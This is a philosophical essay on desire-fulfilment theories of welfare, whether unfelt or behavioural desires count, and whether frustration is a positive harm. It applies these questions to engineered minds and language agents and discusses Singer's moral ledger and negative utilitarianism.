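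If desires stop counting at death, the results are awkward for created minds. An engineer who made the composer's music unplayable by erasing the files a minute before shutting the composer down would harm it, but erasing them a minute after the shutdown would not.

### What leaves someone cold

*Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* (Alwood 2023) gives the most developed recent defence of the experience requirement, using an argument that desire theorists often make against objective lists. They complain that these lists allow things to benefit people whom those things leave cold. Alwood agrees that a benefit cannot leave someone emotionally cold, and takes this to mean that the person must have a good feeling about it. If you never learn that a desire has been fulfilled, its fulfilment gives you no such feeling. The complaint therefore counts against most desire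 theories too, and it favours hedonism or a list on which every item includes some enjoyment.

The argument works only if "cold" describes what a person actually feels, not what she would feel if she knew. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, describes three violinists at a party who are too engrossed in playing to notice whether anyone is listening, and who never find out. Newbie would be thrilled to have an audience. Diva takes an audience for granted and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck just wants her fee. Pallies thinks an attentive crowd is very good for Newbie and an inattentive one very bad for Diva, while Paycheck is unaffected either way. In his view, things are good or bad for us because we are disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in them, even if the feeling never comes.

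That is at least as natural a reading of "cold" as Alwood's. The composer would be delighted to learn that it had a listener, so having one is hardly something to which it is indifferent. (Whether being ignored harms the composer or merely deprives it of a benefit depends, for Pallies, on whether it is more like Diva or more like Newbie.)

*The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* supports the requirement with a different argument. A theory of welfare should explain both which beings have a welfare and what welfare consists in, and the two explanations should fit together. If things we never feel can make our lives better or worse, it is puzzling why a being should need feelings to have a welfare at all. A desire theorist who defines desire by feeling can answer that a being without feelings has no desires of the relevant kind to frustrate.

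### Harm to beings without feelings

The cases of Judy and the violinists support the claim that frustrated desires can harm a being with feelings even when it doesn't feel the frustration. They have no bearing on whether frustrated desires can harm a being that has no feelings at all.

A twin of the composer could write and promote its music in the same way but never feel anything. The feeling-based definition of desire is close to a view that Fehige explores in *Instrumentalism*. On this definition, the contented composer wants a listener because it would feel sad if it thought nobody listened, even though it never thinks so. The twin wants nothing in this sense, so the lack of a listener can harm only the composer.

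On a behavioural definition of desire, both want a listener, because both try to get one. A theorist who counts all such desires will say that lacking one harms both. She could add feeling as a separate condition for having a welfare, but she would then need to explain why feeling matters.

Behavioural definitions of desire also apply to thermostats. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, would give a thermostat's "preference" an extremely tiny weight, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for thirty seconds. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, is more worried about corporations, which pursue aims in a sophisticated way even though hardly anybody thinks they have a welfare of their own.

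Mogensen concludes that only desires involving some positive emotional state, or a disposition to have one, can contribute to welfare. But he also argues that emotions may not have to be conscious. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how participants said they felt, but they affected how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Critics suspect that the participants had conscious feelings too slight or brief to report. Even if the reactions were unconscious, they were very weak, so they provide little evidence about whether strong unconscious emotions would matter.

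Mogensen discusses a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan about a planet of robots that we know lack conscious experience. They make friends and raise families. A scientist is about to cut open a small one when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks that cutting it open would be wrong, and that having preferences which guide behaviour is enough to make the robots matter. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but attributes our reaction to the mother's apparent emotion, since nobody reacts this way to the break-up of a corporation. He also concedes that we may be unable to imagine her desperation without imagining some conscious feeling as well, which seems a serious reason to discount the case.

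If he is right about unconscious emotion, a feeling-based definition doesn't exclude every unconscious being. It would exclude the twin only if the twin has no emotions, conscious or unconscious. Pallies's version is stricter because by feelings he means pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

### Do language agents have desires that count?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems may have welfare whether or not they are conscious. Their main example is the characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 in a simulated town called Smallville. A program stores each character's goals and observations as sentences, and a language model uses the relevant ones to plan the character's day. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and adjusted its plans accordingly.

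Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of desire, this character wanted to hold a party. It acted in ways that tended to bring one about, its actions made good sense given that goal, and a stored sentence expressing the goal helped cause its behaviour. If getting what you want is good for you, the party was good for the character.

They acknowledge that the argument fails if desiring something requires a disposition to feel pleasure and the characters can't feel any, but they reject that account of desire. Someone might act purely from duty, without expecting any pleasure, and we could recognise the desires of intelligent aliens before knowing whether they were conscious. Both points show that "desire" can be used in a sense that doesn't involve feeling. Heathwood and Mogensen accept this but deny that fulfilling desires in that sense benefits anyone.

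Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also try to answer Heathwood on his own terms. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning from its basic goals, rather than through compulsion or habit. This test works for the drug addict but not for the pizza case. Someone who leaves the last slice because being polite is one of her basic goals has reasoned from that goal, so the test counts her as attracted to going without, which is the result Heathwood's distinction was supposed to avoid.

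Much of the remaining dispute is about whether consciousness is a separate condition for having a welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour a principle they call Simple Connection, on which anything that can possess something good for its possessor has a welfare. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, then add one unchanging experience of a white visual field. It is hard to believe that the addition would make the being's fulfilled desires start to matter. They think the same of a constant mild pleasure.

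Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that the added pleasure has nothing to do with the being's desires. If the being instead felt motivated by its goals and satisfied on reaching them, we would readily say that reaching them was good for it. He grants for the sake of argument that unfelt fulfilment can benefit a being that is able to feel, but denies that it can benefit anything else. Health may be good for us, and an orchid can be healthy, but it doesn't follow that the orchid has a welfare.

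Both sides come close to the feeling-based definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude from their example that whatever consciousness contributes must be tied to particular goods, and Veit wants feelings to be tied to the agent's goals. If feeling is part of wanting something, in the sense that matters, that tie already exists, so one can accept Simple Connection and still deny that an agent without feelings has anything to gain or lose.

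Sleep is a harder case for Veit, because a person's desires can come true while she is unconscious, and she may say on waking that her life has improved. So a defender of the consciousness condition has to weaken it to require only the capacity for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a being could then have welfare without ever having an experience. Veit accepts this. If scientists duplicated a human, froze the copy before it woke and destroyed it five years later, he would say that the copy had welfare, at a level of zero.

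The Smallville characters ran on GPT-3.5, and more capable systems make the case stronger if behaviour is what matters. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk about agency and moral standing, suggests that they don't. It applies Keith Frankish's phrase "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" to language models, meaning that they have complex models of the world but goals as thin as a thermostat's. Mogensen raises a different obstacle. On many theories, emotions involve sensing the state of one's own body, and language models typically have no body to sense. He admits that such theories may describe only how emotions arise in animals.

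Better behavioural evidence will not settle this. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) uses verbal and behavioural tests to study what a model prefers, and assumes that satisfying those preferences is connected to its welfare. Heathwood and Mogensen would question that assumption. Such tests can show that a system reliably pursues something, but a system that would be glad to get it might make the same choices as one that would feel nothing.

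Veit ends with a human example that supports the feeling-based view. Suppose you have a desire that you can never become conscious of. It influences your decisions, but you feel no attraction to its object, and getting it would bring you no pleasure. Veit would not think his life had improved if he learned that he had unknowingly pursued and fulfilled such a desire. If that is right, fulfilling a purely behavioural desire adds nothing to a life, even when its owner has feelings about other things. It is then hard to see why the same kind of desire should count for the composer's unfeeling twin.

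## Whether frustration is a positive harm or only a missing good

So far, a frustrated desire of strength *s* has counted as −*s*. Someone could reject that figure and still accept that unfelt frustration matters to the composer's welfare. She might say that a listener would have been worth +10 to the composer, so without one the composer gets 0. On this view, the composer has missed something good but has not been harmed.

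Whether a mind meets a welfare floor can depend on whether frustration is bad in itself or only a missing good. Suppose the floor is at zero, the level of a life that is neither better nor worse than no life at all. If frustration is only a missing good, it cannot push any mind below that level. An engineer could give a mind a thousand strong desires and leave every one unmet, and the mind would still meet the floor as long as nothing else was bad for it. If frustration is bad in itself, the same mind could be far below the floor. The same problem arises with higher floors. A mind that gets 25 units of welfare from other sources will meet a floor of 20 if its unmet wish of strength 10 counts for nothing, but not if the wish counts for −10.

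### Kagan's robust bads

Kagan (2014) pointed out in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* that it is far from obvious how to derive an account of what is bad for us from an account of what is good for us. If knowledge is good for us, the corresponding bad might be ignorance or false belief. Heathwood (2022) notes in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* that ignorance looks like a poor candidate, because everyone is ignorant of infinitely many truths and nobody's life is infinitely bad for that reason.

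A complete theory of welfare needs what Kagan calls robust bads, which lower a person's welfare in their own right and are not merely worse than some alternative. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, imagines setting out to buy an ice cream and being stopped by excruciating back pain. He loses the pleasure of the ice cream and also suffers the pain. Losing a pleasure can leave someone with zero welfare, but only something like the pain can make his welfare negative.

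Kagan doubted that frustration is a positive harm, as pain is. A fulfilled desire has two ingredients, wanting something and getting it. If you get something you never wanted, you miss the benefit you would have had from wanting it, but nobody thinks this harms you. So it is unclear why wanting something and not getting it should harm you either. Kelley replies that wanting a thing changes your relationship to it, because you then care whether you get it. This explains how the two cases could differ, but doesn't show that they do.

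Kagan's argument treats a fulfilled desire as a robust good, which antifrustrationists deny. They can reply, as in the case of Kate's pill, that if fulfilment only leaves you at neutral, frustration must leave you below neutral.

Orexigenicists can't use that reply, but the view that unmet desires never cause harm has implications they would find hard to accept. Mathison describes Ryan, who can't get past the first chapter of his novel, whose partner has left him, and who wants good health but has chronic pain. If only fulfilled desires affect welfare, Ryan's welfare is zero. It would stay at zero however many more of his desires went unmet, and fulfilling a single trivial desire would raise it above zero.

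One could try to repair this by measuring the proportion of a person's desires that are fulfilled, but then someone whose only desire was for Jell-O, and who got it, would be doing better than someone with many fulfilled desires and a few disappointments.

### Two cloudy days

Heathwood thinks Kagan overlooked the most useful comparison. Kagan compared wanting something and not getting it with wanting it and getting it. Heathwood instead compares two days when it isn't sunny, one when you don't care whether it is and one when you want it to be.

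1. Suppose that fulfilled desires are good for you.
2. The day on which you don't care is neutral, because it contains no fulfilled desire and, we can stipulate, nothing else that is good or bad for you.
3. The day on which you want sun is worse for you than the day on which you don't care.
4. So the day on which you want sun is below neutral, and must contain a robust bad.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3. It is the same judgement most people make about Kate's pill when the tree stays green, and it is plausible in both cases.

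It doesn't follow that the frustrated desire is the robust bad. People who want sun usually also dislike cloud, and the dislike might be what makes the day worse. Philosophers call a negative attitude of this kind an aversion. An aversion is realised when its object is the case, as when you hate cloud and the sky is cloudy. (Heathwood calls such an aversion satisfied and Kagan calls it frustrated, which makes the literature confusing to read.)

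### Four views about what is bad

Heathwood compares four views of what is bad for us if fulfilled desires are good for us. On the frustration view, only frustrated desires are bad for us. On the aversion view, only realised aversions are. Pluralists count both. On the deflationary view, the frustration and aversion views don't differ, because being averse to something is the same as wanting it not to be the case.

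The table shows the welfare each view would assign if every attitude had strength 10. The pluralist's −20 comes from adding the two bads together, though a pluralist could deny that they add up this way.

| View | Frustrated desire without an aversion | Realised aversion without a desire | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Aversion | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Pluralist | −10 | −10 | −20 |
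| Deflationary | cannot occur | cannot occur | −10 |

The deflationary view is right about desires in the purely behavioural sense. If you are disposed to get rid of a smell, you are thereby disposed to bring it about that there is no smell, and on this definition that is all it takes to want its absence. Anyone who attributes welfare to artificial agents on behavioural grounds can therefore probably ignore the dispute. (Kelley thinks the two attitudes may differ even in behaviour. If you want Adam to be on time, you are delighted when he arrives, but if you are averse to his being late, you are relieved.)

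Desire and aversion are more clearly distinct if they involve feeling attracted or repelled. Heathwood imagines a creature so simple that it can respond only to what is in front of it. It tastes something foul and hates the taste, but it cannot think of the taste being absent. It has a realised aversion and no desire for the taste to be absent, so the deflationary view is false of it. On the frustration view it scores zero, which seems clearly wrong.

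Somebody might well build a mind that can have aversions but not desires, since simple minds are presumably easier to make than complex ones. Heathwood remarks that such creatures at least cannot have frustrated desires. An antifrustrationist who counted desires and ignored aversions would have to give such a mind the best possible welfare score even if it hated everything it experienced. So antifrustrationists need to count aversions somehow, whether or not they also count frustrated desires that involve no aversion.

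### The wine and the Nobel Prize

Mathison's objection to the frustration view starts from a case of Sumner's. You are enjoying a cheap bottle of wine but want an expensive one, which you think you would enjoy much more. On the frustration view, that unfulfilled desire lowers your welfare, but it seems more natural to say that you are doing fine and could be doing better. Similarly, most of us like getting surprise presents but don't resent the days when none arrive.

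Heathwood replies that the cheap wine is a distraction. Suppose you have no wine at all. If you don't want any, your welfare is neutral, and if you wish you had the expensive bottle, you seem to be worse off. If the unmet wish is bad for you then, it is hard to see why it would stop being bad when someone hands you a glass of decent wine. This reply is good, but it relies on the same intuition as the cloudy days example. Someone who imagines a person untroubled by the lack of wine may not share that intuition.

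Mathison's other main example involves risk. Richard and Susan are equally accomplished scientists whose lives are alike except that Susan wants to win the Nobel Prize this year. She enjoys the thought of winning and isn't troubled by the thought of not winning. If she told a friend, the friend would probably say how wonderful winning would be. A friend who believed the frustration view should be alarmed, because Susan has acquired a desire that will almost certainly go unfulfilled.

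Suppose Susan's wish has strength 10 and she has a 1 per cent chance of winning. If a fulfilled desire is worth +10 and a frustrated one −10, the wish has an expected value of −9.8. In general, a desire of strength *s* with a chance *p* of fulfilment then has an expected value of (2*p* − 1)*s*, so it is worth having only if it is more likely than not to be fulfilled. Antifrustrationism gives fulfilment no positive value, so the expected value is −(1 − *p*)*s*, which is −9.9 for Susan and never above zero for anyone. On the aversion view, losing does not lower her welfare, so the expected value is *ps*, or +0.1.

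These numbers make the frustration view look rather joyless, but the example is less decisive than it seems. Susan enjoys thinking about the prize, which could easily make up for a small harm, and it is hard to judge her desire separately from that enjoyment. Mathison says he has no clear intuition about whether Susan or Richard is luckier. He objects to how clearly the frustration view favours Richard.

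Mathison accepts that failure can be a positive harm. For example, Hannah has always wanted children and learns that she cannot conceive. This harms her as well as depriving her of the good that motherhood would have brought. Mathison attributes the harm to Hannah's aversion to being childless, whereas Susan is not averse to being without a Nobel Prize. Our strongest desires often come with aversions of this kind, which may be why the frustration view seemed right.

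### Desires that lapse

A defender of the frustration view might say that Susan's desire isn't frustrated. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue that desires have conditions as well as objects. You might want a beer tonight on condition that you still feel like one then. If the condition holds, your desire is satisfied if you get the beer and frustrated if you don't. If the condition fails, your desire is cancelled and is neither satisfied nor frustrated. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their work, gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. There is no Santa, so he doesn't have a nice Christmas, but it would be odd to call the child's wish frustrated.

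McDaniel and Bradley think all desires are conditional. A desire we would ordinarily call unconditional has a condition that holds whatever happens, so nothing can cancel it.

Cancelled desires presumably leave a person's welfare unchanged, so they give the frustration view the neutral outcome it seemed to lack. Mathison accepts this, but he doesn't think it helps with Susan. Her wish surely has conditions. She wouldn't want to win through a friend's threats to the jury, or if the excitement would kill her. But in an ordinary year those conditions hold and the jury chooses someone else, so her desire is frustrated. Similarly, you might want the expensive bottle of wine only if someone else is paying, or only in good company, but those conditions can hold while you still don't have it.

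To cancel Susan's desire whenever she loses, we would have to give it a condition such as "if I am going to win". A desire with that condition could never be frustrated. If we gave everyone's desires conditions like this, there would be no frustration left to count under the frustration view.

### Ants and television

Pallies (2022) gives a more systematic argument in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*. He very much wants not to be covered in ants. He loathes the idea, but he takes it for granted that he will be free of them and isn't especially pleased about it. He would also love to be on television, and he daydreams happily about being interviewed, but he isn't upset that it will probably never happen.

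He compares each desire with not caring either way, which he sets at zero. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Desire | Fulfilled | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 |
| To be on television | +5 | −1 |

No theory that makes both benefit and harm depend on the strength of a desire can give these results. Suppose the two desires are equally strong, so that fulfilling either is worth +*x* and frustrating either is worth −*y*. If *x* is large, dreading ants makes Pallies much better off every day that no ants appear. If *y* is large, his pleasant daydreams about television make him much worse off. If both are small, it hardly matters to him whether his greatest hopes or his greatest fears come true.

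It doesn't help to say that these desires are usually faint because their objects are remote. Pallies imagines seeing himself on a screen in a shop window and believing for a moment that he is on television. His desire is vivid but frustrated, since the screen only shows a live picture of the street. But if he laughs at his mistake and walks on, it seems wrong to say that his welfare fell sharply in the meantime.

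Pallies concludes that an ordinary desire is a mixture of attraction and aversion, and that its strength is something like the sum of the two. It is good for you to get what attracts you and bad for you to get what repels you. Suppose the composer's wish for a listener combines an attraction of strength 7 to having one with an aversion of strength 3 to being ignored. Having a listener is then worth +7 to the composer, and lacking one is worth −3. On the frustration view, lacking one is worth −10.

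Under antifrustrationism, *x* is zero. That gives roughly the right result for the ants, since being free of them is worth almost nothing and being covered in them is bad. It gives the wrong result for television, because it implies that being interviewed would do Pallies no good and merely hoping for it would harm him. Similarly, Pallies finds the Buddhist idea that we would be better off without desires plausible for aversions, which can hurt us when they are realised and don't benefit us when they aren't. On his account, antifrustrationism is roughly correct about aversions but mistaken about attractions.

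Heathwood agrees that Pallies has the better argument against the frustration view, but says that it does not refute pluralism. A pluralist could hold that frustrated desires are bad, but less bad than fulfilled desires are good, and that avoided aversions are good, but less good than realised aversions are bad. This view would also produce the lopsided figures in the table.

### The beer and the shirt tag

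To decide between pluralism and the aversion view, Heathwood looks for a desire without any accompanying aversion. In his example, you are on a train from Edinburgh to St Andrews and hear a rumour that the company will be handing out free Belhaven beer. You would love one. The rumour turns out to be false, and you don't mind at all.

Heathwood admits that his first reaction favours pluralism. If you aren't going to get a beer, it seems to him slightly worse to want one than to have no interest in it. An aversion theorist can reply that we find it hard to imagine wanting something without minding its absence, so we unconsciously add the aversion. This explanation is speculative until there is some evidence for it.

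His evidence is that he sometimes feels his shirt tag at the back of his neck and dislikes it. When he can't feel it, he is still averse to the feeling but takes no particular pleasure in its absence. He is confident that avoiding the feeling makes him no better off than if tags had never bothered him. If avoiding something he is averse to isn't good for him, he reasons, then perhaps a frustrated desire isn't bad for the passenger on the train.

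Heathwood also argues that a pluralist who accepts two bads but only one good has an oddly lopsided theory. The aversion view is simpler, and it doesn't count a single disappointment twice when someone both wants a thing and hates being without it. Aversion is also the more natural opposite of desire. The opposite of being tall is being short, not merely failing to be tall, and likewise the opposite of wanting what you have is hating what you have. He tentatively accepts the aversion view and thinks reasonable people can disagree.

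The shirt tag example shouldn't persuade an antifrustrationist, because Heathwood assumes that if there is nothing good about an avoided aversion, there is probably nothing bad about a frustrated desire. An antifrustrationist holds that attitudes do us no good when the world matches them and harm us when it doesn't. The world matches Heathwood's aversion to the tag but not the passenger's wish for a beer, so she would expect 0 for the tag and a small negative number for the beer. Her theory also avoids the lopsidedness that troubles Heathwood, because it has no goods at all. But she still has to explain why being on television would do Pallies no good.

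Fehige and Wessels answer instead that desire, as they define it, already includes aversion. This explains the case of the creature with the foul taste, provided that hating the taste is enough for a frustrated desire and the creature doesn't also have to think of the taste's absence. Susan's case is still a problem. If attraction and aversion are both kinds of desire, and every frustrated desire counts in proportion to its strength, her cheerful hope of a prize counts against her as much as an equally strong dread that came true.

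### A mind that doesn't mind

Kelley offers a more principled reason to treat Susan's hope and a realised dread differently. He thinks that desire theorists who deny that something can benefit a person it leaves unmoved should also deny that something can harm a person it doesn't bother. Suppose Jason has always wanted to be an architect but lacks the talent. If he hates the thought of never becoming one, his failure is bad for him. If he is at peace with it and expects to find other things to do, he has only missed a benefit. Heathwood wonders whether this begs the question. It may, since a defender of the frustration view thinks that Jason's unmet desire already connects him to his failure closely enough for it to harm him.

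Disappointment also raises a difficulty for aversion theorists. Fanciullo, in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, compares a day spent staring at a wall without emotion with a day of nothing but disappointment, and thinks the second is clearly worse. An aversion theorist has to say that the disappointment is bad because the person is averse to feeling it. Fanciullo objects that a person who is aware of getting what she is averse to feels anxiety, which is also bad, so explaining that badness requires a further aversion to the anxiety, and so on without end. The regress seems avoidable, because people can dislike an itch without being anxious about it. Fanciullo's simpler point, that disappointment seems bad whether or not anyone has a separate attitude towards it, is harder to answer.

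The aversion view doesn't automatically excuse the engineer who built the composer. The composer would grieve if it learned that nobody listens. If a disposition to be upset is enough for an aversion, the composer is averse to being ignored, and the fact that nobody listens counts against its welfare. If an aversion has to be felt, the composer has no aversion to being ignored.

The engineer could avoid the question by building a composer more like Susan. It might have a hundred hopes, each of strength 10, for things like listeners, prizes and a concert in Vienna. It would be delighted by the thought of fulfilling any of them but not troubled by the thought of missing out. If every hope failed, its welfare would be −1,000 on the frustration view but zero on the aversion view, the same as that of a mind that had never hoped for anything. On the aversion view, a welfare floor of zero would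 therefore give the engineer no reason to fulfil any of its hopes.

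## How frustration is added up across a life and a world

Adding up the composer's hundred failed hopes gave −1,000. That sum left out how long the composer held each hope, and it covered only one mind. Deciding what to do on the basis of antifrustrationism requires totals for whole lives and populations, and a rule for acting on them.

Antifrustrationism is only a claim about which states are good or bad, and someone could accept it while thinking that morality is mostly about keeping promises. Preference-based negative utilitarianism adds that we should choose the action that leaves the least total frustration. Fehige leans this way when he suggests that maximisers of preference satisfaction should call themselves minimisers of preference frustration.

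### The sum for one life

The simplest formula multiplies the strength *s* of each frustrated desire by the time *t* for which its owner holds it, adds up the results and puts a minus sign in front:

*V* = −(*s*₁*t*₁ + *s*₂*t*₂ + …)

Skow uses the same product of intensity and duration, but on the standard desire theory he describes, fulfilled desires also add to welfare.

Suppose Mina wants to live by the sea, with strength 5, and to be reconciled with her brother, with strength 3. She holds both desires for ten years. For two years she also wants to own a telescope, with strength 1. She gets to live by the sea and own a telescope, but her brother never speaks to her again.

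| Desire | Strength × years | Outcome | Negative total | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House by the sea | 5 × 10 | Fulfilled | 0 | +50 |
| Reconciliation | 3 × 10 | Frustrated | −30 | −30 |
| Telescope | 1 × 2 | Fulfilled | 0 | +2 |
| Whole life | | | −30 | +22 |

Now suppose a friend gives Mina ten new interests, each of strength 2 and lasting five years, and she satisfies them all. Her balance rises by 100, to +122, while her negative total stays at −30. Reconciling with her brother would have raised the balance by only 60, so on that measure the new interests are worth more to her. If she fails to satisfy one of the ten, the balance still rises, to +102, but the negative total falls to −40.

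A negative utilitarian adds lives together in the same way. If Mina's neighbour is at −12, the two of them total −42. Who bears the frustration doesn't affect the sum, so one mind at −42 is as bad as forty-two minds at −1. A floor of −20 for every mind would rule out the single mind at −42 but allow the forty-two at −1.

Many desires are only partly satisfied, which matters more to an antifrustrationist than to other desire theorists. Skow lets a desire be satisfied to any degree between 0 and 1, and on his scheme even a slightly satisfied desire isn't frustrated at all. He mentions another scheme, on which a desire satisfied to degree *r* is frustrated to degree 1 − *r*. He thinks the choice between them is a matter of convention, but it can't be for someone who counts only frustration. If the composer wants a thousand listeners, with strength 10, and gets one, the desire scores 0 on Skow's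 scheme and −9.99 on the other. Hemmerich uses the second scheme in his formula for antifrustrationism, and it gives the more believable result.

Hemmerich's revised formula subtracts the strength of frustrated desires and of realised aversions, and gives everything else zero. If an aversion were instead written as a desire with negative strength, Pallies's loathing of ants would have strength −5. The minus sign in front of the original formula would then turn this into +5 on every day without ants, and he could improve his life by loathing more things.

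### From less suffering to less frustration

Negative utilitarianism began as a view about suffering. In 1945 Karl Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian "Maximise happiness" with "Minimise suffering". He was not a utilitarian, however, and meant this as one principle of public policy among several. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, asks what it could mean to give priority to suffering.

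Giving priority to suffering might only be practical advice, since relieving misery is usually more efficient than creating happiness. Classical utilitarians can accept that. A stronger version gives suffering extra weight, so that it takes, say, three times as much happiness to make up for it. Fricke objects that we can compare amounts of happiness and suffering only by asking which combinations people prefer. If someone thinks a concert is just worth the headache it will give her, it is hard to see why the concert should have to be three times as good.

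The strongest version holds that no amount of happiness outweighs any suffering. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this makes painless killing look like a kindness, because almost everybody has some unpleasant moments ahead. Fricke adds that, on this view, it would be better to stab someone quickly than to let him face several days of toothache.

He then tries letting a person's happiness make up for their own suffering, but not for anyone else's. In his example, the number before each slash is the amount of happiness and the number after it is the amount of suffering.

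| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 / −5 | 4 / −6 | 2 / −6 |
| Second person | 3 / −1 | 3 / −1 | 6 / −1 |
| Classical total | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Suffering only | −6 | −7 | −7 |
| Uncompensated suffering | −3 | −2 | −4 |

Each theory ranks a different world best. The compensating version favors World 2, where the worse-off person does best overall. Like a welfare floor, it counts only shortfalls below zero. But it also requires sacrificing any number of happy lives, if necessary, to slightly ease one life that is not worth living, because death only deprives happy people of happiness.

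Fricke's remedy is to count preferences. Most people want very much to go on living, so killing them frustrates a strong desire. The rule becomes "Minimise unfulfilled preferences", which he measures by multiplying their number by their average intensity, as in the formula above but without the durations. On this rule happiness can outweigh suffering whenever the person would rather have both than neither. But, as Fricke admits, other people's combined preferences can outweigh one person's wish to be free of suffering, so the rule doesn't answer Popper's complaint about making some people suffer for the happiness of others. The rule also requires killing a being that has no preference about living or dying if even one of its future desires would go unmet.

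His own proposal counts only the unfulfilled preferences that the agent could have fulfilled by choosing differently. A child will want many things that no parent could provide, and under this proposal the parents aren't at fault when those wants go unfulfilled. But they are at fault if they could foresee that the child would prefer never to have been conceived, because they could easily have fulfilled that preference.

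In one of Fricke's cases, the interests of parents and child conflict. Without a child, the parents are at −1 because their wish for one is unmet. If they have a child but put their own interests first, the child is at −2. If they put the child first, they are at −3, which they would never choose. Fricke's rule forbids them to have the child because −2 is worse than −1, even though the child, once born, couldn't reasonably demand more from them. He finds this defensible but is also drawn to the opposite answer, so he sketches a variant adapted from T. M. Scanlon, on which an action is wrong only if someone affected has a good complaint about it. The child has no such complaint, provided it finds its life worth living.

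Both versions are probably too lenient on makers of minds. Unlike a parent, an engineer could choose to give a mind a desire that nobody can fulfil. Under Fricke's rule, that desire would count against her only if the mind would prefer not to have it.

### Singer's ledger

Peter Singer came to a similar view through a problem about killing. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that animals without self-awareness are replaceable, meaning that creating a new animal with an equally good life can make up for painlessly killing another. He thought people were different because they want to go on living. In a 1980 review of the book in *The New York Review of Books*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new people's desires couldn't also make up for the frustrated desire to go on living.

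Suppose a woman's desire to live has strength 100. Under orexigenicism, leaving her alive is worth +100. Killing her and creating three people with equally strong, fulfilled desires is worth −100 + 300, or +200, so on that view the killing is an improvement. In the same magazine that August, Singer replied that creating a preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels that debit. On this debit view, the killing leaves the ledger at −100 however many people are created afterwards. Singer also observed that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water.

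Singer kept the ledger in the second edition, in 1993, but it seemed to put every life with any frustration below zero. He therefore suggested a baseline, an amount of frustration that a life can contain before it counts as negative. Hemmerich writes the value of a life as *L* − *F*, where *L* is this allowance and *F* is the frustration. Mina's *F* is 30, so her life is worth +20 if *L* is 50 and −10 if *L* is 20. Nothing about her desires determines which *L* is right, and Singer conceded that the baseline looks ad hoc. A floor of zero with an allowance of 50 is the same as a floor of −50 with no allowance, and people can have reasons for tolerating a certain amount of frustration, so the baseline is easier to defend as a policy than as a fact about Mina.

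Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, noted that the second edition also makes the value of creating and satisfying a desire depend on whether the whole experience is desirable. Persson thought this sounded like classical utilitarianism and was hard to reconcile with the ledger. If working up a thirst before a cold drink is pleasant overall, it should count as a gain, but on the ledger, satisfying the thirst only brings the balance back to zero.

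In the third edition, in 2011, Singer added goods that don't depend on preferences, such as love, knowledge and pleasure. *The Empty Universe* (Jean Kazez, 2011) explains his reasons with an example. If somebody tricks you into craving marshmallows, feeding you some only undoes the harm, which supports the debit view. But if nothing else has value, that view ranks a lifeless universe first, which Singer didn't want to accept. Kazez thinks it is good to have preferences about who is president or what music to listen to, even if you don't get your way. Neither the ledger nor the orexigenicist balance can count an unsatisfied preference as good.

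Jeff McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that the addition doesn't save Singer's position, because the goods in a new life either can outweigh frustrated desires or they can't. If they can, the goods in enough new lives will outweigh one person's frustrated desire to live, and people are replaceable. If they can't, no amount of love or knowledge in a child's life will make up for its inevitable frustrations, so having children is wrong. Singer wanted to avoid both conclusions, but it is hard to see how he could have.

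McMahan also thinks the debit view is true of only some desires. Bernard Williams called a desire conditional if it matters only on the assumption that you will stay alive, and categorical if it gives you a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, and quenching it may well just return you to neutral, though McMahan reports that a drink can be an intense pleasure if you are dehydrated enough. Wanting to write a book can be categorical. We acquire such desires as we grow up. McMahan argues that if acquiring and fulfilling them did us no good, then as far as preferences go, nothing in anybody's life would be positively good.

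Fehige accepts roughly that conclusion, so the argument works better against Singer than against him. Another of McMahan's points applies to both. We fulfil our categorical desires as life goes on and need new ones. A defender of the ledger might say that we already want to develop new desires, but the debit view gives us no reason to want this, since fulfilling them would bring no benefit and some might go unmet. This seems right, though a more modest reply still stands, which is that a new hobby serves old desires, such as the desire not to be bored.

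McMahan cites Bertrand Russell's idea that happiness requires going without some of what we want, because people enjoy striving. How much this troubles an antifrustrationist depends on when an unfulfilled desire starts to count as a debit. Suppose a novelist has a desire of strength 5 to finish a book, and she finishes it after ten years. If she only wanted to finish it someday, the desire was never frustrated and her score is 0. If she wanted every day to have finished it already, her score is −50, and finishing does not make up for the wait.

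### Comparing worlds without a grand total

Adding up frustration across people requires a single scale for everybody's desires. Fehige's Pareto principle for possible people can rank some worlds without one. An ordinary Pareto principle ranks one outcome above another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Fehige extends this to people who exist in only one of the outcomes. Someone who never exists has no frustrated desires, so never existing is as good for her as getting everything she wants.

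| | World A | World B | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −5 | −5 | −5 | −2 |
| Bo | Never exists | 0 | −3 | −3 |

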